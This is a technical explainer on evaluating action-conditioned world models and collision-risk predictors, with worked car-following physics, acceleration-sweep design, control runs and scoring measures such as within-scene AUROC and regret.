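No other action appears in this expression. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, examined how trained models handle the actions that the expression leaves out. They used LeWorldModel and the related Sensorimotor World Model, which is also trained to recover the action from two successive states. The four tasks were TwoRoom, Push-T, a cube-moving task and Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints.

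For 10,000 recorded transitions per task, they held the state and the recorded next state fixed and nudged the action a short way in the direction that most reduced the prediction error. When the nudged action gave a lower error than the recorded one, the model was predicting the recorded outcome better from an action nobody took than from the action that produced it. This happened often. It was less common with larger nudges, but in several combinations of model and task it remained frequent even at the largest nudge they tried.

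Wang and colleagues then reset the simulator to the recorded state and executed 1,000 of these nudged actions for each model, task and step size. On average, the nudged actions missed the recorded outcome, and larger nudges missed it by more. A planner trying to reach that outcome would have preferred the nudged action and ended up further away.

Some of this is unavoidable, since any imperfect model has a direction in which its error falls, at least for a tiny step. The useful comparison is with an ideal predictor, which returns the average next state μ(a) for each action. Write the recorded next state as μ(a_t) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero. The expected squared error under another action a is then

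‖μ(a) − μ(a_t)‖² + E‖ξ‖²,

because the cross term averages out. The second term is the error under the recorded action, so the alternative can never do better on average, though it may do so on a single noisy transition.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, action-consequence alignment, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the nudged actions in a batch have a lower average error than the recorded ones. It needs no new data. With it, the Sensorimotor World Model's success rate rose from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of TwoRoom, from 66.0% to 71.4% on Reacher and from 81.4% to 84.4% on Push-T. They tuned the penalty separately for each task, so the smaller gains are probably overstated.

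The action-consequence alignment penalty is zero for a model that ignores the action, because the model's error is the same for every action. The penalty corrects a model that misreads the action, but it cannot by itself make a model use an action that it ignores.

*ActSWM* (Gan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses world models that ignore the action. Each model was given a stretch of recorded play from the video game Minecraft and predicted 32 steps ahead twice, once with the player's recorded actions and once with every action set to zero. The table shows the cosine similarity between the predicted and real future vectors near the end of the rollout, where 1 is a perfect match.

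| Model | Recorded actions | All-zero actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, 3 past steps | 0.239 | 0.244 | −0.005 |
| LeWorldModel, 32 past steps | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| The same, trained on multi-step predictions | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

More history and longer training rollouts turned a poor predictor into an excellent one but did not make it use the actions. The past frames reveal so much about where the player is heading that the model can extrapolate from them alone, which Gan and colleagues call *context collapse*. The third model is the best in the table by the usual measure, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between actions.

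ActSWM changes the loss in two ways. One term penalises the model when its predictions under recorded and all-zero actions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The other term requires a small network, the readout, to recover each action from the change between successive states. Gan and colleagues keep the readout fixed at its random starting values, because a trainable readout could satisfy the loss by adjusting itself while the predictions stayed close together. When they trained the readout together with the model, the gap was 0.592, but the match under recorded actions fell to 0.698.

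The gap is large partly because training pushes apart the same two predictions that the test compares. The planning results are better evidence. With the same planner and 20 attempts per task, ActSWM mined a stone block 19 times and LeWorldModel 10 times, and they built a pillar 17 and 11 times. On the short task of placing a torch, they did almost equally well, succeeding 20 and 19 times. With so few attempts, the difference in pillar-building could still be luck.

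A loss that rewards separation also doesn't measure whether the separation is correct. On an empty road, braking and accelerating lead to very different positions but the same negligible collision risk. A driving model trained this way would still need a risk head that has learned which differences affect collision risk.

### A small network may not work out the geometry

Suppose the training data did contain the outcome of every candidate action in every scene. A network that receives the scene and the actions side by side would still have to work out whether they lead to a collision, and that takes some computation. In the simplest case, the ego vehicle follows a car that keeps a steady speed on a straight road. Let g be the gap and v the closing speed, and let the candidate be a sequence of accelerations a_1, a_2, … that each last δ seconds. After n steps the gap is

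d_n = g − nδv − δ² Σ_{i=1}^{n} (n − i + ½) a_i,

and the vehicles collide if d_n reaches zero at any step within the horizon. With 16 steps, the first acceleration affects the final gap 31 times as much as the last one, because its effect on speed has longer to build up. The network has to discover these weights, and the rule that one contact at any step is enough, from labels that record only whether a collision happened. Steering adds a second dimension, and each further road user adds another moving gap.

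A risk head that uses a world model only has to recognise a collision in the predicted states. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) compares two small risk heads of the same size on simulated navigation and a robot arm. The head that received the state with the actions appended ranked candidates barely better than guessing, while the head that received predicted future states did far better. Each state came with 17 candidate plans, so a shortage of alternative actions probably doesn't explain the poor ranking. However, training used only 128 states per task, and more states might have narrowed the difference.

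The geometry is much easier when the candidate is one constant acceleration a over a horizon H. If the vehicles are still closing at the end of the horizon, they collide when

a ≥ 2(g − vH)/H²,

which gives the 1.3 m/s² of the opening scene. A small network could plausibly learn a boundary like that. A predictor with appended actions may therefore respond correctly to constant accelerations and still fail on the varied sequences that a planner such as Qu and colleagues' generates.

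## How is a sweep over candidate accelerations set up?

Most of the effort in an acceleration sweep goes into keeping everything except the acceleration the same between runs and working out what the risks should be. Running the predictor is quick by comparison. Researchers have settled parts of the procedure in related experiments, many of them with robots, and whoever runs the test has to decide the rest.

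In the worked example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a car moving at 12 m/s in the same lane. The horizon is 4 s. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published test.

### Choosing the scene and freezing it

A scene is informative only if the correct risk differs between candidates. Otherwise, a predictor that ignores the action can be right for all of them. For example, if the gap is 5 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s, the ego vehicle must brake at 6.4 m/s² to avoid contact, so the correct risk is near 1 for every gentler candidate. If the car ahead is 200 m away, the correct risk is near zero for every candidate.

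The scene also has to suit the predictor's horizon. The risk head built by Qu and colleagues has a horizon of 1.6 s, and in the example the vehicles would collide within that time only if the ego vehicle accelerated at 9.5 m/s², which hardly any car can do. The correct curve for that predictor is therefore flat at zero, and a later moment, when the gap is about 13 m, would make a better test.

Scenes should also be new to the predictor. Qu and colleagues took the recorded collisions for their offline test from the training data, so, as they note, the test measures what the head has learned from those situations. They test new situations in their closed-loop trials instead.

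Once the tester has chosen a scene, every input that describes it up to the present stays fixed: the camera frames, the tracks of other road users, the map and the ego vehicle's own recent motion. Many predictors receive the ego vehicle's past speeds and accelerations, and writing the candidate acceleration into the latest of these to make the input look consistent would change the scene. A car that is now at 20 m/s after braking at 3 m/s² for a second was doing 23 m/s a second ago, and its driver was presumably reacting to something. A predictor may be right to give that history a higher risk, so the sweep would be comparing braking in one scene with holding speed in another. Because hard braking and danger often occur together in recordings, this mistake would tend to make braking look dangerous even if the predictor handles planned braking correctly.

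In a sweep, only inputs that describe the future may change. A predictor whose only acceleration input is the current acceleration is state-only, so it has no future input to sweep. A network that carries memory between time steps needs the same saved memory restored before every run, or earlier candidates will affect later predictions.

### The grid, and what happens after the action

The grid should cover the accelerations the vehicle can achieve. On a dry road, most cars can brake at about 8 m/s², and at 20 m/s few can accelerate at more than about 3 m/s². Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, used a similar limit to clean recordings of expressway traffic, discarding accelerations beyond 8 m/s² in either direction as implausible. Only 0.046% of the frames exceeded it. An ego vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 2.5 s, and its speed has to be held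 at zero for the rest of the horizon so that the continued deceleration doesn't move it backwards.

Candidate accelerations should be spaced most closely where the correct risk changes fastest. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a sweep in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, although they vary the path instead of the acceleration. Their learned score, FutureRisk, rates a 4 s drive from 0 to 1 by how close it came to an unsafe encounter and for how long. It is not strictly a predictor, because it uses the other vehicles' actual motion. They took one collision from the DeepAccident dataset, kept the other vehicles' motion fixed, and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways by 55 amounts between 0 and 6 m. A geometric check for overlapping vehicles switched from collision to no collision at about 2.15 m, between two shifts only 0.02 m apart. Evenly spaced shifts would have been 0.11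 m apart, so the sampling must have been denser near that boundary.

FutureRisk changed smoothly, by at most 0.019 from one shift to the next, which Luo and colleagues consider a strength. But the sizes of all its increases and decreases added up to only 0.19, so moving the path from a collision to ample clearance changed the score by no more than that. This is a small response to such a large difference, though one scene is limited evidence.

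The tester must also decide how long each acceleration lasts and what the ego vehicle does afterwards. In the worked example, the vehicle holds the acceleration for the full 4 s. The planner in *CoSel* uses candidates that last 2 s, then assumes the vehicle continues straight at its final speed until the end of the horizon. When a planned path is shorter than the 4 s window, Luo and colleagues likewise extend it at constant velocity.

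This assumption about the future can change measured risk considerably. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI²-Active Safety*, estimated the time to collision in recorded highway traffic. A network forecast the surrounding vehicles, taking the ego vehicle's assumed path into account, and a collision check compared the two. They then changed the assumption about the ego vehicle's controls:

| Assumed future of the ego vehicle | Estimated chance of a collision within 5 s |
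|---|---|
| Keeps its latest acceleration and turning rate | about 0.5% |
| Keeps its recent average acceleration and turning rate | under 0.24% |
| Replans its controls at every step | under 0.24% |
| Keeps its speed and direction (standard time to collision) | 3% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the standard calculation also projects the other vehicles' motion in straight lines. Across the first three rows, the estimate still roughly doubles depending on the assumption. Wu, Li and colleagues consider the low figures more credible because highway crashes are rare, but they did not check the figures against crash outcomes.

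A sweep should follow every candidate acceleration with the same continuation, the one used to produce the predictor's training labels. Continuous replanning is a poor way to isolate the effect of the first action, because a good replanner will soon correct a bad first action.

### Running the predictor

If the predictor uses random numbers, two candidates can get different risks by chance. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off. Some world models also draw random numbers to generate each rollout, so the tester can give every candidate the same random seed, or run each one with the same set of seeds and average the results.

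The robot experiments in *Risk-Triggered Search* used this kind of control by tying the random numbers to the task and time step, so that two versions of a planner that should behave identically would draw the same numbers. The two versions took the same actions in all 1,968 pairs of runs. Hardware can also affect the output. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) found that one accuracy measure shifted by 2% to 4% between two kinds of processor because of rounding. Repeating the first candidate at the end of the sweep is a quick way to check that its output has not changed.

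### The reference curve for one scene

In the example, elementary physics is enough to produce the reference curve. Let the ego vehicle hold an acceleration a and the car ahead hold an acceleration b. The closing speed starts at 20 − 12 = 8 m/s, so the gap after t seconds is

d(t) = 25 − 8t − ½(a − b)t².

At the end of the horizon this becomes

d(4) = −7 − 8(a − b),

which is zero or less when a − b ≥ −0.875.

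That condition would miss a collision if the gap could close and reopen before 4 s. The gap starts to reopen before 4 s only if a − b is below −2, and its smallest value is then 25 − 32/|a − b|, which is more than 9 m. So the vehicles collide within 4 s exactly when a − b is at least −0.875.

If the car ahead keeps its speed, b is zero and the correct curve is a step from 0 to 1 at a = −0.875. Real drivers are less predictable. Suppose that b follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². A collision occurs when b ≤ a + 0.875, so the correct risk is

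R(a) = Φ(a + 0.875),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x.

| Candidate a (m/s²) | a + 0.875 | Correct risk within 4 s | Outcome if the car ahead keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.125 | 0.017 | Gap never falls below 14.3 m |
| −2 | −1.125 | 0.130 | 9 m left at 4 s |
| −1 | −0.125 | 0.450 | 1 m left at 4 s |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.809 | Contact after 3.1 s |
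| +1 | 1.875 | 0.970 | Contact after 2.7 s |
| +2 | 2.875 | 0.998 | Contact after 2.4 s |

Under the formula, a car that brakes hard enough rolls backwards after stopping, but this doesn't matter here. The car ahead would stop within 4 s only if it braked at 3 m/s² or more, and all the candidates in the table collide in that case.

The exact risks depend on the assumed spread of the other driver's behaviour. With a standard deviation of 2 m/s², the collision risk would be 0.144 instead of 0.017 when braking at 3 m/s², and 0.925 instead of 0.998 when accelerating at 2 m/s². The candidates would still rank in the same order by risk, so a tester who is unsure about the spread can trust the order more than the values.

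No simple formula gives the collision risk in a scene with several vehicles or with drivers who react to one another, so the tester has to simulate it. Starting from one saved state, the simulator runs each candidate acceleration many times while varying the other drivers' behaviour, and the share of runs that end in a collision estimates the risk. With n runs and a true risk p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a hundred runs at a true risk of 0.45, the standard error is 0.05. At a true risk of 0.017, a hundred runs have an 18% chance of containing no collisions.

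It helps to reuse the same hundred accelerations of the car ahead for every candidate. In the example, if one of these leads to a collision at a given ego acceleration, it also does at every higher ego acceleration, so the simulated curve cannot dip by chance.

Laughter copied a simulated world in this way, though for a different purpose. It made 4,200 copies of the simulation at chosen moments in 700 car-following scenarios, and made the leading car brake in each copy. When the gap was 12 to 20 m and the leading car braked at 6 m/s², the share of copies that ended in contact rose from 0.22 to 0.60 as the following car's acceleration at the moment of copying increased.

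Laughter calls this evidence of a causal effect, but the design leaves room for doubt. The leader's braking was scripted, but the follower's acceleration apparently came from its driver model, whose settings ranged from timid to aggressive. The followers that accelerated hardest may also have been the ones that kept braking too gently. To produce a reference curve, a tester has to set the acceleration in each copy rather than sort the copies by acceleration afterwards.

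The choice of driver model can also make a reference useless. Laughter's pilot run used the standard settings of the intelligent driver model, a common formula for how one car follows another. None of its copies ended in contact, because the simulated driver keeps very large gaps. A reference curve from such a simulation would be zero for every candidate, so a flat predictor would match it perfectly.

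### How holding time and horizon change the right answer

Return to the worked example, but let the ego vehicle hold its acceleration for only h seconds and then keep its speed. By the end of the horizon H, the acceleration has changed the distance it travels by ah(H − h/2) instead of ½aH². The effect shrinks by the factor

k = (h/H)(2 − h/H),

and the correct risk becomes Φ(ka + 0.875).

| Acceleration held for | Correct risk at −3 m/s² | Correct risk at +2 m/s² |
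|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.017 | 0.998 |
| 2 s, as in *CoSel* | 0.085 | 0.991 |
| 1 s | 0.331 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 s | 0.766 | 0.835 |

A nearly flat curve of predicted risk against acceleration is correct if each candidate acceleration lasts 0.1 s, but badly wrong if it lasts 4 s. Before calling a predictor insensitive, testers need to know which of these cases it was trained to predict.

The horizon can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose the car ahead keeps its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s². After 4 s there is still 1 m between them, so a 4 s horizon counts the action as safe. But the ego vehicle is still closing at 4 m/s. Setting 25 − 8t + ½t² to zero gives t = 8 − √14, so contact follows at 4.26 s. To avoid contact altogether, the ego vehicle has to lose the 8 m/s difference in speed before it has used up the 25 m gap, which takes

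8² / (2 × 25) = 1.28 m/s².

All braking between 0.875 and 1.28 m/s² counts as safe over 4 s and ends in a crash soon after.

A planner that replans every 0.1 s can still brake harder later, but the longer it waits, the harder it must brake. If it waits 4 s, it has 1 m left and must brake at 8 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

If the other car keeps its speed, the latest possible impact comes at 2 × 25/8 = 6.25 s, so a horizon of that length includes every collision. For the uncertain driver, the reference then becomes Φ(a + 1.28). Extending the horizon from 4 s to 6.25 s raises the correct collision risk from 0.450 to 0.610 for braking at 1 m/s², and from 0.017 to 0.043 for braking at 3 m/s². The 4 s figures are correct for collisions within 4 s, but they understate the collision risk of the whole manoeuvre.

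Luo and colleagues found the same problem when they compared driving planners on short simulated clips. In one clip, the VAD planner hit no one within the 4 s window, so the geometric check recorded no risk. But by then its path had come within 3.4 m of another road user, closing at about 4 m/s. Their learned score was 0.975 for this path, slightly higher than the 0.962 for another planner's path that collided after 0.6 s. This clip accounted for almost all the difference between the two planners' average scores.

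Qu and colleagues plot predicted collision probability against the time left before impact, with a line marking when the impact enters the 1.6 s horizon, so a reader can see where a low prediction is correct. An acceleration sweep could similarly mark the candidate whose impact falls exactly at the end of the horizon, which is −0.875 m/s² in the example with a steady car ahead.

### Two physical measures that can serve as references

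A collision probability cannot distinguish between candidate accelerations that are all nearly certain to lead to a crash, or all nearly certain not to. Physical measures of how hard it would be to avoid a crash can still rank them.

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, propose a risk measure called evasive acceleration. It is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that keeps two road users from touching over a chosen interval, such as 7 s. They assume that each road user would otherwise continue at constant speed, either straight ahead or at its present rate of turning. They calculate the measure for all four combinations of these motions and average the results.

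For one car directly behind another, their formula for braking alone is the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap. In the example, this gives the same 1.28 m/s² as before. The full measure would be lower, because shifting sideways by a car's width of 2 m before contact at 3.1 s takes only about 0.4 m/s². A sweep that varies only longitudinal acceleration should therefore use the braking figure, since none of its candidates includes swerving.

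Evasive acceleration describes a scene and not a candidate, so by itself it gives only one point on the curve. One way to adapt it is to carry out each candidate for 1 s and then calculate how much braking would still be needed:

(8 + a)² / (2(17 − a/2)).

This gives 0.68 m/s² after braking at 3 m/s², 1.88 m/s² after holding speed and 3.13 m/s² after accelerating at 2 m/s². Cheng and colleagues did not test this adaptation, but it follows from their formula and gives the candidates different values even where the collision probability is almost 1.

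Their own results suggest that the measure tracks danger well. They compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 44,180 conflicts that did not end in a crash. From 1.5 to 0.1 s before impact, evasive acceleration separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.934, while the best other measure reached 0.865. The two groups came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart, but this would have helped the other measures too. The method handles only two road users at a time and gives accelerations of the same size the same weight in every direction.

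Laughter's measure, counterfactual closing-acceleration risk, concerns what would happen if the car ahead suddenly braked. The leader brakes at once at a rate b_L. The follower keeps its present acceleration α for a reaction time t_r, then brakes at a rate b_F. If g₀ is the gap at the start and s_min is the smallest gap that results, the score is

1 − s_min/g₀,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, so that contact scores 1. Laughter's central setting is 6 m/s² for both braking rates and 1 s for the reaction time.

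The measure was designed for recorded traffic, where α is the follower's measured acceleration. A tester can substitute a candidate acceleration, but the method sets negative values of α to zero, so every level of braking gets the same score as holding speed. If the gap in the example is 60 m instead of 25 m, that score is 0.69, compared with 0.75 for accelerating at 1 m/s² and 0.82 for accelerating at 2 m/s². Without the zeroing, braking at 3 m/s² would score 0.51. As published, the measure can therefore serve as a reference only for the accelerating half of the grid. At the original gap of 25 m, it is no use even for those candidates, because a sudden stop by the leader causes contact for all of them and the score is always 1.

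The new measure's main strength is that it covers situations where the usual time to collision is undefined because the follower is not yet faster than the leader. These made up 51% of the 745,540 frames that Laughter analysed, and the measure gave a risk above zero in 98.8% of them. Its absolute level is less reliable. In the simulated copies, it predicted contact in 16.5% of cases, but contact occurred in 30.2% because the simulated followers braked more gently than 6 m/s². It also ranks cases only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between the predicted and actual smallest gaps.

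### Control runs

A control run is a sweep whose correct result the tester knows in advance. The simplest uses an empty, straight road. No candidate on the grid leads to a collision there, so the curve should be flat and close to zero. If predicted risk rises with acceleration, the predictor is assigning risk to acceleration itself, and part of the rise in the car-following scene may have the same cause. A recording of an empty road is safer to use than a recording with a car erased, since the edited scene may look unlike anything in the training data.

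Another control checks the test software by running the whole grid with the same dummy action given to the predictor each time. The curve should be exactly flat, and any slope means that something other than the action is changing between runs. Zero acceleration works as the dummy action here, although in other tests it is a poor substitute for "no action" because it is a real instruction to hold speed. A state-only predictor can also be used for this check. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, the state-only risk head had a within-scene AUROC of exactly 0.500, as expected.

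Shuffling gives each scene an action from a different scene. If accuracy falls, the model was using the action input. Karim and Chlon ran this control on four sets of robot and physics tasks. Their models predicted a future camera view in compressed form. The table gives the true future's average rank by similarity to the prediction, so lower is better.

| Tasks | Model without actions | Model with correct actions | Same model with shuffled actions |
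|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA (two-armed robot) | 186.2 | 97.7 | 635.8 |
| LIBERO-10 (robot manipulation) | 80.9 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 179.9 | 349.9 | 547.7 |
| iPhyRE (simulated physics) | 172.6 | 31.3 | 173.9 |

In the iPhyRE row, the benefit of the action disappears when the action is wrong, as a tester would hope. PushT shows why the control is not enough. Shuffling the actions made the predictions much worse, so the model was clearly using them, yet it would have predicted better without any action. On LIBERO-10, the model did almost as well with the wrong actions as with the right ones, so most of its advantage over the model without actions must have come from something else. Karim and Chlon note that a drop after shuffling shows that a model uses the action, but not that its prediction stays the same when the same commands are given in another form.

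Karim and Chlon tested that second property. Robot software can write a movement command either as a target position for each joint or as an offset from the joint's current position. Either form can be converted to the other if the current position is known. They trained models on target positions and then gave them the same commands as offsets. On a task with a two-armed robot, the model's accuracy at picking the correct action out of 32 fell from 53.1% to 15.4%, compared with 3.1% for guessing. The average rank of the true future worsened by a factor of 2.6 to 13.4 across three datasets.

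Those experiments used small networks and did not involve driving, but driving commands also come in several formats. For example, braking at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s for four seconds can also be written as target speeds of 17, 14, 11 and 8 m/s at the end of each second. Scale matters too. If a network was trained on accelerations divided by 5, a tester who enters −3 is testing braking at 15 m/s². The resulting curve might be flat or erratic, and the tester could easily blame the predictor for a mistake in the test.

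To guard against this, the tester can pass a few recorded actions through the same conversion as the candidates and check that the predictor gives the same risks as with the original recordings. If the predictor is meant to accept two formats, the tester can run the sweep in both, and the two curves should match. Training on both formats does not guarantee this. It raised the robot model's score on the unfamiliar format from 15.4% to 40.1%, though its score on the original format fell from 53.1% to 44.3%. On PushT, models trained on both formats still sometimes made nearly opposite predictions for the same command.

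## How is the response turned into a score?

To compare predictors over hundreds of scenes, a tester has to reduce each risk curve to a few numbers, and every way of doing so loses information. The table shows the reference curve for the car-following scene in the worked example, along with the curves of three invented predictors.

| Candidate acceleration (m/s²) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
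| Reference curve | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.450 | 0.809 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| Predictor A, flat | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Predictor B, reversed | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Predictor C, compressed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Predictor A returns the average of the reference curve for every candidate. Predictor C puts the candidates in the right order but squeezes their risks into a narrow band. Their scores on seven measures are:

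| Measure | Reference curve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range: largest minus smallest risk | 0.98 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Slope between −1 and 0 m/s² | 0.36 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Steps with the wrong sign | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Rank correlation with the reference | 1 | undefined | −1 | 1 |
| Within-scene AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Extra true risk of the action rated safest | 0 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0 |
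| Error in predicted changes, relative to the true changes | 0 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.90 |

In the formulas, R(a) is the reference risk of candidate a and R̂(a) is the predicted risk.

### Range and slope

The range of a risk curve is

max_a R̂(a) − min_a R̂(a).

This score immediately reveals a flat predictor and needs no reference curve. But it ignores the direction of the response, so the reversed predictor B scores more than twice as high as C.

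Dividing by the reference range makes different scenes comparable. The Action Following Score in *World Action Verifier* (2026) is a similar ratio for predicted states instead of risks. It compares the distance between a model's predictions for different actions with the distance between the simulator's outcomes. In driving, Khanzada and colleagues found that their best trajectory model reproduced a median of 0.65 of the observed spread between candidates, so it compresses the spread, though much less than C does.

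Subramanian (2026) reports far smaller ratios in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*. He ran a simulator of soft objects twice from the same saved state, once with the recorded push and once with a push from another episode. The ratio was the squared distance between the model's two predictions divided by the squared distance between the two encoded true outcomes. Even among the pairs with the most visible differences, its median was 0.005 for one trained model and 0.022 for another. In unsquared distance, the predictions moved only about 7% and 15% as far as the outcomes did.

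Such a ratio is unreliable when the true change is close to zero. In 41.5% of Subramanian's one-step pairs, the two pushes produced identical images, so no model could be expected to tell them apart. Subramanian excluded pairs with a negligible true change and reported medians, because a few tiny denominators can dominate a mean. On an empty road, where the reference range is zero, a tester can report only the plain range.

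The local slope is

[R̂(a + δ) − R̂(a)] / δ,

where δ is the step between two candidates. The slope has a sign, so it separates B from C, but the result depends on where the tester measures it. Between −1 and 0 m/s², C's slope is a twelfth of the reference slope. Between +1 and +2 m/s² it is about a third, because the reference curve has almost levelled off there. The most informative place is where the reference is steepest.

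Very small steps are also unreliable with a simulated reference. Even near its steepest point, the reference rises by only 0.04 over a step of 0.1 m/s², which is less than the standard error of an estimate from a hundred independent runs.

### Wrong-sign steps and rank agreement

The wrong-sign share looks at each step from one candidate to the next:

V = (steps where R̂ moves in the opposite direction to R) / (steps where R changes by more than ε).

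The tolerance ε prevents noise in the reference from determining the sign. Where harder braking is always safer, V is the share of steps that violate braking monotonicity. The flat predictor A has no wrong-sign steps because its prediction never changes. V therefore needs to be reported with the number of ties, which is five out of five for A.

Each wrong-sign step is a counterexample in the sense of *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020), meaning a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order. The two inputs must come from the same scene. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026), which used tables of personal data such as income and heart-disease records, violation rates from randomly paired records barely tracked whether a model was monotonic, with rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.38. Some models that violated monotonicity almost everywhere had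 the lowest violation rates. In driving, a random pair might compare braking behind a stopped lorry with accelerating on an empty road, and a correct predictor would rate the braking case as riskier.

V also looks only at neighbouring candidates. Suppose a predictor returns 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. Only one step in five has the wrong sign, yet every braking candidate gets a higher risk than every other candidate. Kendall's rank correlation catches this because it compares all pairs:

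τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

Here 6 of the 15 pairs are in the right order and 9 are in the wrong order, so τ is −0.2. Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, leads to the same conclusion about predictors B and C. It is undefined for A because all of A's ranks are tied.

Khanzada and colleagues report the share of candidate pairs that a model orders correctly. It was 0.734 for the model above, compared with 0.5 for random ordering. If there are no ties, this corresponds to a τ of 0.47. They ranked candidates by a combination of clearance, forward progress and comfort, so the figure doesn't measure collision risk alone.

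Like AUROC, a rank correlation shows whether the risk score responds to the action only if the tester computes it within each scene. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.655 between a robot's collision-risk score and its collision rate over 419 episodes. A score that ignored the candidate action could achieve the same correlation.

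### Within-scene AUROC

Within-scene AUROC needs only yes-or-no outcomes. In a scene where n₊ candidates collide and n₋ do not,

AUROC_s = (1 / n₊n₋) Σ_i Σ_j [1 if R̂(a_i) > R̂(a_j), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise],

where i runs over the colliding candidates and j over the others. If the car ahead keeps its speed, holding speed and both levels of acceleration end in contact and the three levels of braking do not. That gives nine pairs. C orders all of them correctly, B none, and A ties on every one.

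The relation to ordinary AUROC follows from sorting all collision and non-collision pairs by whether their two members share a scene. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the general formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs from the same scene. With one recorded action per scene, λ is zero and the first term disappears. In the earlier example with nine empty roads and one stopped queue, λ was 1/19, which is why guessing at the queue cost the state-only predictor so little.

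Even a perfect predictor may score below 1. If the tester runs each candidate many times, with the car ahead behaving independently, and pools the runs of the scene, a few gentle accelerations will end safely and a few gentle brakings will not. The reference curve then scores 0.94, which is the ceiling for judging a predictor.

Scenes in which every candidate collides, or none does, drop out because they have no pairs of colliding and non-colliding candidates. Within-scene AUROC therefore doesn't measure false alarms on an empty road. The tester also has to choose how to weight the remaining scenes. A scene with three collisions among six candidates has nine pairs, and a scene with one collision has five, so counting every pair equally gives evenly split scenes more weight. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) dealt with both issues in recordings of people exercising.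 Only 51 of its 60 combinations of person and exercise contained both correct and incorrect repetitions. It averaged over people, then repeated the calculation weighted by pairs to see whether the weighting mattered.

*Risk-Triggered Search* used within-scene AUROC to compare three risk heads on TwoRoom, a simulated navigation task, and Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task. A plan counted as hazardous if it broke the task's safety rules, for example by entering a forbidden zone. Each head had 327,425 parameters, used the same labels and training procedure, and ranked 17 candidate plans per test state.

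| Input to the risk head | TwoRoom (95% interval) | Reacher (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Present state and planned actions | 0.547 (0.476 to 0.622) | 0.527 (0.421 to 0.630) |
| Future states predicted by a world model | 0.791 (0.733 to 0.844) | 0.791 (0.700 to 0.874) |
| Gain of predicted states over appended actions | 0.243 (0.145 to 0.337) | 0.263 (0.119 to 0.405) |

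Both intervals for appended actions include 0.5, so the head that received those actions may have learned nothing about them. The intervals also extend to 0.62 and 0.63, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest skill. The evidence for a gain from predicted states is much stronger, because the intervals for that gain are well above zero on both tasks. Still, a score of 0.791 means that about one pair in five was in the wrong order. The forbidden zones were also stationary, whereas other road users move.

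### When the right order leads to the wrong decision

A planner needs an action, so a natural measure is the extra true risk it incurs by trusting the predictor:

R(â) − min_a R(a), where â is the candidate with the lowest R̂.

Predictor B rates accelerating at 2 m/s² as safest, and choosing that action adds 0.98 to the risk. Predictor A rates all the candidates equally, so choosing one at random adds 0.55 on average. Predictor C rates the hardest braking as safest, and choosing it adds nothing to the risk.

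A rule that always picked the hardest braking without looking at the scene would do so too. The measure is a real test only if that rule does badly in some scenes, for instance with a car close behind, or if the tester also penalises stopping. Khanzada and colleagues penalised stopping. Their normalised regret is the value lost by a choice, where 0 means always picking the best of the thirteen candidates. It was 0.267 for always copying the expert and 0.150 for choosing with the model's predictions. Always braking gently gave 0.615, worse than the 0.466 for picking at random. But a combined value can hide a loss of safety. The model's choices left an average of 3.3 cm less clearance than the expert's and so failed a check the researchers had set beforehand.

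Predictor C has no wrong-sign steps, perfect rank agreement, a perfect within-scene AUROC and no extra risk. But a driving system that vetoes every action with a predicted risk above 0.3 would block all six actions if it used C, because C's lowest output is 0.50. The blocked actions would include braking with a true risk of 0.017. With the reference curve, the same system would allow braking at 2 or 3 m/s² and block the rest.

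C also fails when the planner uses its predicted risk as a penalty, because that risk varies too little between actions to outweigh the differences in return. For example, if the predicted return rises by 2 points for each extra m/s² of acceleration and the planner subtracts 50 times the risk, it brakes at 3 m/s² with the reference curve, but with C it accelerates at 2 m/s² and almost certainly crashes. Testers should therefore calculate the extra true risk of the action that the planner's decision rule selects, as well as that of the action with the lowest predicted risk.

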